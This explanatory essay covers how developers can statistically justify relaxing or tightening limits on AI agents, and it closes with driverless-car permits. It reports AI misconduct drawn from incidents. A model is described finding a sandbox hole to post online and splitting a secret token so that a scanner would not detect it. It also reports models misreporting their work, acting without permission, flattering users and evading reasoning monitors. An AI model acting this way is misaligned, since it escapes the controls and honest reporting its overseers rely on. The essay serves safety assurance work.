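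Failures also come in clusters. If the agent misbehaves only with certain computer set-ups, the trial in 20 organisations has tested only 20 set-ups, however many tasks each organisation ran. If all 20 had no failures, the upper bound on the share of organisations where the agent would misbehave is 14 per cent. Clean results from 200 organisations would lower that bound to 1.5 per cent, even if they ran no more tasks in total than the original 20. Bishop and colleagues consider it tolerable to treat mishaps as independent when they are rare, but warn that a small trial can't sample all the conditions in which a later fleet will run.

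The formulas give no useful answer about attackers. The developer can instead record how many hours skilled people spent trying to make the agent misbehave and how far they got.

Developers can mislead themselves by looking at the data repeatedly. Suppose the agent's true rate is 5.8 events per million tasks, so a 13-day trial has a 5 per cent chance of being clean. If the developer responds to each bad trial with a repair that doesn't work and restarts the count from zero, it has a 40 per cent chance of getting a clean trial within ten attempts. Even a stopping rule that looks reasonable can weaken the test. If the developer plans to stop after 3 million clean tasks, but to continue to 4.74 million if it sees one event, an agent with a true rate of exactly one per million has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5. The developer should therefore choose the amount of exposure beforehand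 and keep failed trials in the count, unless it can show that the repair removed the cause.

It is a mistake to use evidence gathered under a limit to justify relaxing it. The agent in the trial could draft emails but not send them, so its 520,000 clean tasks contain no evidence about whether it would send emails to the right people. Some evidence can carry over when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. That ratio depended on 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, and adding more winter driving brought less and less benefit. Permission to send email makes an agent's work more dangerous, so even this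 ratio would give too much weight to its earlier tasks.

Records can also be too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They found that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A log that records only "task failed" would have the same weakness.

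The developer may also be wrong about something in its safety case. Suppose, as Strigini (2025) does, that an argument puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment can be. Strigini's remedy is strictly monitored operation without surprises or accidents, so even a harmless event should delay relaxing a limit if it was ruled out in the safety case.

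### What else can support a gate

A developer that understands how a failure happens can test for it much more efficiently. Suppose the agent logs in to outside systems only when it is stuck and has come across a password, a situation that arises in one task in a thousand. To show that the overall login rate is below one per million tasks, the developer has to show that the agent logs in fewer than one in a thousand times when that situation arises. By the rule of three, 3,000 staged tests with no logins would be enough, instead of 3 million ordinary tasks. The staged tests will miss any logins that happen for another reason, so the developer needs good evidence about the cause. The tests also have to be realistic enough that the agent doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

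Understanding the cause of a failure also matters when repairing it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most methods for predicting software reliability assume that repairs work, although a bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removes. The surest way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

A separate barrier can make the target easier to reach. If the firewall blocks 99 per cent of unauthorised connections, the agent can attempt one in every 10,000 tasks and still cause only one event per million tasks. Showing that attempts are this rare takes 30,000 tasks without an attempt, which is less than a day of the trial. Showing that the firewall is this effective takes about 300 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in Britain's nuclear industry, where assessors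 following the guidelines were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to rely on separate safety systems for any further reliability they needed. Multiplying the two rates would understate the risk if the agent tended to find the connections that the firewall lets through.

Developers can judge a repair sooner by counting frequent warning signs than by waiting for accidents. If the firewall blocked 40 suspicious attempts during the trial and only five in the same number of tasks after a repair, the developer would have strong evidence of improvement within two weeks. Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to establish how closely such indicators track real accidents. Here the connection is fairly direct, since each blocked attempt would have been an event without the firewall.

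Finally, the developer can take a smaller step. After the 13-day trial, it could run 400,000 tasks a day for eight days. If those tasks were also clean, it would have 3.72 million clean tasks, and at 81 per cent detection the upper bound would be 1.0 per million. This would take 21 days in all, compared with 93 at the trial's original volume. On the uniform prior, the second stage has only a 14 per cent chance of being clean, so the developer should plan for failure. But if it stops at the first event it detects, it can expect only about 1.2 events before the alarm, plus any that occur while it is stopping the agent.

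### Relaxation in practice

Microsoft's Bing Chat is an early example of relaxing a limit in many small steps. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 with no cap on conversation length. In long conversations it sometimes became confused or rude. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), this problem had not appeared in internal testing. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures were evidence that the limit would inconvenience few people, but not that five turns were safe.

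Within days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns. It raised the limit again to ten on 8 March, when an executive said steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the testing (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023). The limit was 20 by the end of March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023) and became 30 on 1 June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

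Raising the limit in small steps made sense, because a cap of five turns gave Microsoft no evidence from users about longer conversations, and each increase let it observe slightly longer ones. But Microsoft announced no measure of quality and no result that would have stopped the next increase, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it raised the limit because of evidence or because users complained. This was tolerable when the risk was rude answers, since users could close the chat, but the same method would be much too informal for an agent that can make payments.

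Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports that a software regression briefly cut the limit on conversations from eight turns to six. That did no harm, but a similar mistake in the other direction would have relaxed the limit without anyone deciding to.

Users relax limits themselves when the developer lets them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their time.

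This trust does not prove that the agent is safe. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using it, so those who remain are more likely to have had good ones. Each user's record is also short. After a user has approved 1,000 tasks without trouble, the upper bound on the event rate is still 3,000 per million. The developer should therefore limit how much freedom any user can grant the agent. It should also count unsupervised tasks separately from supervised ones, because even 100,000 tasks in which a person approved every step are poor evidence for removing the approvals.

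### A gate document

Alsayed (2026) complains in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that AI oversight often stops at reports and dashboards, with little guidance on how to respond to bad results. A gate document specifies the response before the trial begins. The one below, for the agent's first gate, relaxes the limits on users and volume together, because 20 organisations may not have enough work for 400,000 tasks a day. It leaves every other limit unchanged.

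| Entry | What the developer writes before the trial |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to go from 20 organisations and 40,000 tasks a day to 200 organisations and 400,000 tasks a day |
| Limits that stay | Tools, permissions, network reach, subject matter and 30 minutes of unattended work |
| System | The exact version of the model, filters and settings; the count starts again after a change unless the developer can justify carrying evidence over |
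| Exposure | 520,000 tasks, at least 10,000 in each main kind of work, and no more than a tenth from one organisation |
| Serious events | None detected; after one, the developer holds the limits and investigates |
| Detection | Reviewers correctly identify at least 81 of 100 unauthorised logins that the developer has staged |
| Near misses | An explanation for every blocked connection, and no surprise that contradicts the safety case |
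| Targeted tests | 3,000 staged tasks in which the agent is stuck and finds a password, with no unauthorised login |
| New users | The developer picks half of the new organisations at random from those that apply |
| What remains unproven | The rate could still be 7.1 per million, which would mean about three events a day at the next stage |
| Decision-maker | A named release authority, who signs the result and the reasons |
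| Expiry | Permission ends after eight days or 3.2 million tasks, and the old limits return unless the release authority has approved the next stage |

Because the relaxed limit has an expiry date, whoever wants to keep it has to justify it. If the investigation is late or the release authority is on holiday, the agent goes back to 40,000 tasks a day. Writing down what remains unproven is just as useful, because people may otherwise remember a passed gate as proof that the agent met its tolerance.

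Later gates need a criterion that allows some events, because at 10 million tasks a day even an agent ten times safer than the tolerance would cause about one event a day. The developer could run the agent for a week at 2 million tasks a day and count the events it detects. With 81 per cent detection, it could find up to five in those 14 million tasks and still put the upper bound on the event rate just below one per million. It would have to investigate each one, and if any had shut down a hospital's records, the low average would not justify going ahead.

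## Tightening limits, withdrawing a system and clearing its replacement

Suppose the agent passes its first gate and expands to 200 organisations and 400,000 tasks a day. On the third day, while working for an insurance broker, it finds a password in a spreadsheet and uses it to log in to another company's account on a website. The broker had approved the website, so the firewall let the agent through, but nobody had permitted the login. This is a serious event, so the developer has to tighten the limits.

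### After the alarm

The person on call pauses the session and then turns to the other 199 organisations, because every copy of the agent has the same fault. It is safest to block logins for all of them at once and work out later who was at risk. The developer also has to close the connection to the account, ask the owner to change the password, and stop any programs the agent left running.

The developer should save the session, the agent's written reasoning, the network log, and the exact version of the model, filters and settings before it changes anything. Restoring an old version first could destroy some of these records, and the developer may not be able to recreate the event. When OpenAI replayed past failures of one of its models, it cautioned that the model would not necessarily take the same action again, because of randomness and imperfections in the rebuilt environments.

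The owner of the outside account should hear from the developer that day, even if the developer knows little. After OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, the company waited until its investigation was complete to give the agencies a detailed account. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI now has deadlines for telling the public. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI then publishes it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer.

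The developer then chooses between tightening the agent's operating limits and withdrawing it. Suppose the agent's true rate is three serious events per million tasks, and 95 per cent of those events involve a login.

| Response | Serious events expected per day | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | Nothing |
| Return to 40,000 tasks a day | 0.12 | Nine-tenths of the work |
| Block logins | 0.06 | Tasks that need an account |
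| Do both | 0.006 | Nine-tenths of the work, and tasks that need an account |
| Withdraw the agent | 0 | All of the work |

Blocking logins looks better than cutting the volume, but it works only if the developer is right about the cause. If logins are involved in only half the events, the block still leaves 0.6 events a day. Cutting the volume helps whatever the cause, so it makes sense to do both for a few days, then restore the volume once the developer understands the event. The developer should withdraw the agent if one more event could be disastrous. It should also withdraw the agent if it got past a limit that was supposed to hold, since a narrower envelope would depend on limits of the same kind.

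To find the cause, the developer has to explain why the release tests did not catch the misuse. The agent had passed 3,000 staged tests in which it was stuck and came across a password. At the broker's office it was not stuck, and it used the login only to save time. The developer's theory of when the agent misuses passwords was too narrow, so the developer needs to write new tests as well as repair the agent.

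The release authority should write the conditions for the agent's return before the engineers start that repair, for the same reason it writes gate criteria early. Here it could require the developer to reproduce the event in a staged test, pass 3,000 tests of the new kind, and show that the monitor still catches enough staged logins. The agent would then return at 40,000 tasks a day, and its count of clean tasks would restart from zero.

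OpenAI also resumed training in steps after slowing it in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while the company attacked and strengthened its own research systems and extended its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the models' behaviour.

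### GPT-4o: the users liked it

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please), although it had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI relied on the measurements over the testers' impressions and released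 the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The comparison was very unlikely to catch the problem. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also used these ratings as one of the measures in the comparison. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so a larger canary release with the same measures might have given equally good results.

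OpenAI also thinks the problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, but it is a good reason to test the finished combination as well as each change.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly. It watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It was sensible to make a quick partial fix before the slower, more reliable one. But if the agent in the running example were in general release and its traffic moved back to the old version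 at a steady pace over 24 hours, the faulty version would handle another five million tasks.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the comparison with users looks good. It added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. The promise to act on testers' judgement is probably the most useful of these, because the next problem may also be one that nobody has a test for.

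### The long-running model: back after a pause

OpenAI had never publicly released the model whose failures it replayed, but employees used it under limits and monitoring. It was the general-purpose system that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. It spent an hour finding the hole in its sandbox that let it post its results on GitHub.

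In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

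OpenAI paused access to the model. It reports that it turned the failures into new tests and found that doing better on them also led to safer behaviour in later use. It discovered that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them. It also built the monitor that reviews a whole session. Then it put the model, with the new safeguards, back into a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

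This is close to the procedure a developer should follow. The replay is a good condition for return because it is hard to justify restoring a system that would repeat its old failures. But OpenAI does not report the catch rate or the number of tasks since the return, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. A replay also tests only for old failures. The company says that its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since adjusted them to interrupt people less. Each such adjustment loosens the safeguards slightly, so the developer should replay the old failures again before making it.

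OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. In the month it published this account, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during tests with the monitors off. OpenAI later said retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. The company seems to have had the right protection but not used it everywhere. After a serious event, a developer should look for the same weakness in its other teams and systems, including those that have had no incidents.

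### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

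Jain also described a trade-off. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that doesn't give up is more useful but has more chances to exceed a limit. The same was true of the long-running model. A developer that measures only how many tasks an agent finishes will tend to choose versions that behave this way.

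Holding back an unreleased model is much easier than withdrawing a released one, because no customer depends on it yet. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra in service and could continue to offer it. But an older version may be the safer choice and still be unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks, in simulation, significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

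Some coverage confused this decision with a pause in training that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, after a different model reached the internet from an isolated environment on 20 September. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a weak condition for resuming training because it specifies neither the safeguards nor the evidence that would justify the confidence.

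### The case for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model mainly on its abilities and price. On one test of professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and each task cost less than a third as much. Subscribers to several ChatGPT plans and API users got access on the day of release, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

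OpenAI makes the safety argument in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend, especially when working as an agent. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was less resistant to jailbreaks too, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses to do.

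OpenAI weighed these weaknesses against stronger safeguards around the model. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and tightened access to the least restricted version. At launch, only a small group with separate approval could use the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. The next day, OpenAI wrote that it now prepares safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage.

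The case for release is therefore that the new model behaves about as well as the one it replaces and works under better safeguards. This is reasonable, because refusing the replacement would have left people with GPT-6 Astra, whose own record was flawed. But poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than the model already in service at one part of this, reporting obstacles. OpenAI has not given a numerical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

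Mowshowitz also objects that similar scores mean the developer is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. Models' growing ability to recognise tests supports his view.

Comparing each version only with the last one also allows safety to decline slowly. Suppose a developer accepts any replacement whose rate of serious events is at most 10 per cent higher than its predecessor's. After seven replacements, the rate could have nearly doubled. At the pace of OpenAI's last replacement, seven replacements would take less than a year and a half. The developer in the running example should compare each new version with its fixed tolerance of one event per million tasks, as well as with the previous version.

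### What a successor can inherit

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. By coincidence, the developer in the running example would also need 75 days at its trial volume to show that its agent causes fewer than one serious event per million tasks, even with perfect monitoring and no events. If it replaced its model after the same interval, it would finish collecting the evidence on the day of the replacement.

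Google may have moved even faster. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and by 17 November Mynavi News was comparing OpenAI's new models with another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon reportedly left the Gemini app around then, seven weeks after its unveiling, but this is unconfirmed. At 40,000 tasks a day, a developer would accumulate about two million tasks in seven weeks. If none of them produced an event, the upper bound on the event rate would be 1.5 per million tasks.

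A developer that started from nothing with every version would never catch up. Fortunately some evidence is about things other than the model.

| Evidence from the old version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Vetting of customers and knowledge of how they use the agent | Yes, until the new version attracts new uses |
| Tests of the firewall, timers and permissions | Partly: repeat them if the new version is better at finding security flaws |
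| The monitor's detection rate | No: stage the events again, because the new version may hide its intentions better |
| The record of tasks without a serious event | No, but the developer can run the new version on the recorded tasks |
| Tests built from past incidents | The tests do, their results do not |

To test its barriers against new models, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its isolated research systems, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they should be cut off from.

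Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 recorded tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol. This method compares two versions efficiently because both face the same realistic work and no outsider is at risk. However, the sample is too small to estimate the rate of very rare events well. Even if none of the 54,000 tasks had raised a flag, the upper bound on the rate of flags would have been 56 per million tasks.

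The result of a comparison also depends on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra looked safer than Sol on ordinary programming, but in the AI Security Institute's simulations, it was more prone to unrequested cyberattacks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer should therefore compare versions separately for each main kind of task and focus on those where a failure would do the most harm.

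In a December 2026 article summarised by RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI recommends fixed tests for comparing generations of models, spotting declines and checking repairs, but points out that they cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise them. The developer should keep adding tests based on new incidents and keep some tests out of training.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A developer needs a rule for which changes to a system require clearing it again. Blockport reports that OpenAI revises its safety reports under EU rules if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. OpenAI also reconsiders the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. A six-month check is a useful fallback, but at its recent pace of releases OpenAI would replace the model twice before the check was due.

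The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device in a particular form, and a manufacturer normally has to apply again if it changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety. A manufacturer whose software improves with new data would have to either apply constantly or forgo the improvements. To avoid this, it can submit a *predetermined change control plan* listing the changes it intends to make, which the FDA reviews with the original application. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans.

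In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes each planned change and explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the software, and install the update. It must also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and in combination. Assessing them in combination would have been the most relevant check for the GPT-4o update. The manufacturer can make a change without a new application only if the change falls within the plan and passes the tests.

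One example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA cleared in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. It suits this kind of plan because it does only one task, and heart specialists can judge whether a new version produces better or worse images.

The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent because nobody can list everything the agent does, but it could still work for modest changes. The developer in the running example could agree with its release authority that it may retrain the agent on new file formats or adjust a filter, provided the updated system passes the tests built from past incidents, catches no fewer staged logins, and does no worse on 50,000 recorded tasks. A new tool or a new underlying model would need the full gate. GPT-6.2 Astra could hardly have qualified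 as a planned change, since it was OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach its High threshold for helping to improve AI itself.

A plan settles most questions about whether a change is substantial before anybody has a finished product to defend, which is its advantage over judging each change as it comes. The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons leaves officials to decide afterwards whether a new version is "substantially" different, when a programme may already have paid for it.

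### When the procedure fails

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it had kept the previous version. A developer's first agent has no earlier version to restore. With later agents, the developer may have reassigned the old model's servers to the new one. The old version may also be unable to read files the new one has written, or may have a security flaw that was fixed in the new one. A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping one earlier version running on a small share of the traffic. Anthropic constantly uses this kind of fallback for requests that Claude Fable's filters stop. In one of OpenAI's comparisons, Claude Fable 5.2 switched to a substitute model on nine tasks.

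Customers may also depend on the agent too much for the developer to withdraw it. Suppose each task would take a person 15 minutes. During the first trial, withdrawing the agent would create a day's work for 1,250 people, or about 62 at each organisation, which would be unpleasant but bearable. In general release it would create a day's work for more than 300,000 people, and some customers would have dismissed the staff who used to do it. Similarly, the RAF could not easily ground a helicopter that troops in Northern Ireland needed every day.

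The developer can reduce this dependence while it is still small. It can require customers in critical services to keep a way of working without the agent, and it can occasionally switch the agent off for an announced hour to see what breaks. It can also prepare a reduced version, such as one that can read files but not change them, so that customers keep some of the service during an investigation. Customers had no such partial service when Claude Fable 5 became entirely unavailable for a time in 2026.

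Temporary limits can stay in place after the reason for them has gone. After the event at the broker's office, the developer might block all logins, repair the agent a month later, and forget to lift the block because the engineer who set it has moved to another team. Customers would find ways round it, such as pasting passwords into the agent's instructions, which is worse than the login the developer wanted to prevent.

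A tightened limit should have an owner, a written condition for removal and a review date. If the owner misses the date, the limit stays in place and the review passes to the release authority. An expiry date would be dangerous here, because the protection would end without anybody deciding that the fault was gone. Expiry dates work well for relaxed limits, because the tighter limits return if nobody acts.

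## Driverless cars as a full case

California gave driverless taxi companies narrow permissions, watched how their cars drove, and widened the permissions in steps. It has since taken permissions away from two of the companies, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026.

### Where a car may drive

Engineers call a driverless car's operating envelope its *operational design domain*. It covers the types of road, speeds, weather, hours and area for which the company designed the system. In September 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, put driverless cars into service in parts of San Francisco. The cars could drive only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in nothing worse than light rain and light fog.

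A company can enforce limits on roads and areas with a map, because the car only plans routes along roads its software allows. Weather limits are harder to enforce, since the weather can change after the car has set off. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and failed to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A driverless car needs a safe way to respond when conditions move outside its operating limits. Usually it pulls over, but that can be dangerous too, as Cruise discovered.

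California requires several approvals for driverless cars. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means public use. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which issues pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones. The two agencies do not always approve an expansion at the same time. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to nearly all of Southern California, but Waymo still needed the Commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

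### Waymo's steps outward

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It tested its cars with safety drivers for years before members of the public could ride without one.

| Date | Step | Waymo's main published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the public in Phoenix | 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without, published three weeks after the launch |
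| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours | One million driverless miles with no reported injuries |
| November 2024 to June 2025 | Public service in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta | 7.1 million driverless miles, with 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| November 2025 | Freeways (motorways) around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix | 56.7 million driverless miles, compared with human driving on ordinary streets only |

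The 65,000 driverless miles before the Phoenix launch were very weak evidence of safety. On the Phoenix streets that Waymo uses, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 510,000 miles. A system that had injury crashes three times as often would still have had a 68 per cent chance of driving 65,000 miles without one. Waymo relied mainly on its miles with safety drivers and on simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

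The evidence before the San Francisco decision was better. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* that the first million driverless miles had no reported injuries. Only two collisions were serious enough to compare with a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo now estimates that human drivers would have 3.77 per million in its cities, so a million miles was just about enough to suggest that its cars had fewer injury crashes, but far too few to show anything about deaths.

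Freeways were a bigger step than Waymo's long record suggests. The company had carried its own employees on freeways in Phoenix since January 2024, but its crash comparison covers only ordinary streets. At the launch, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, pointed out that collisions at higher speeds are more severe and that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Almost exactly a year later, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of roadworks and police activity.

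### Comparing Waymo with people

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). The researchers counted the crashes Waymo had reported to the federal government. For the human benchmark, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same counties and types of road, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

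An easy mistake in this calculation is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has been in one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but looks twice as bad when compared with one crash in 200 miles. The choice matters a lot, since Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

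Kusano and colleagues found significantly lower rates of all three outcomes they studied: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent).

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles of driving, up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the reductions it publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

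| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These effects are large, and chance can't explain them. But Waymo's own staff did the research, and the company supplied the mileage. The serious-injury figure is also less certain than the interval suggests, because Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The human drivers also include drunk and exhausted people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison, although the car's age seems to make little difference. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than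 all human-driven vehicles, and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently studied Waymo's crash record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Results varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small.

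The overall reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82 per cent partly because it counts minor bumps, many of which a careful driver can't avoid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

### Why deaths take so long to measure

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

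Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly this distance, but one death in its record raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

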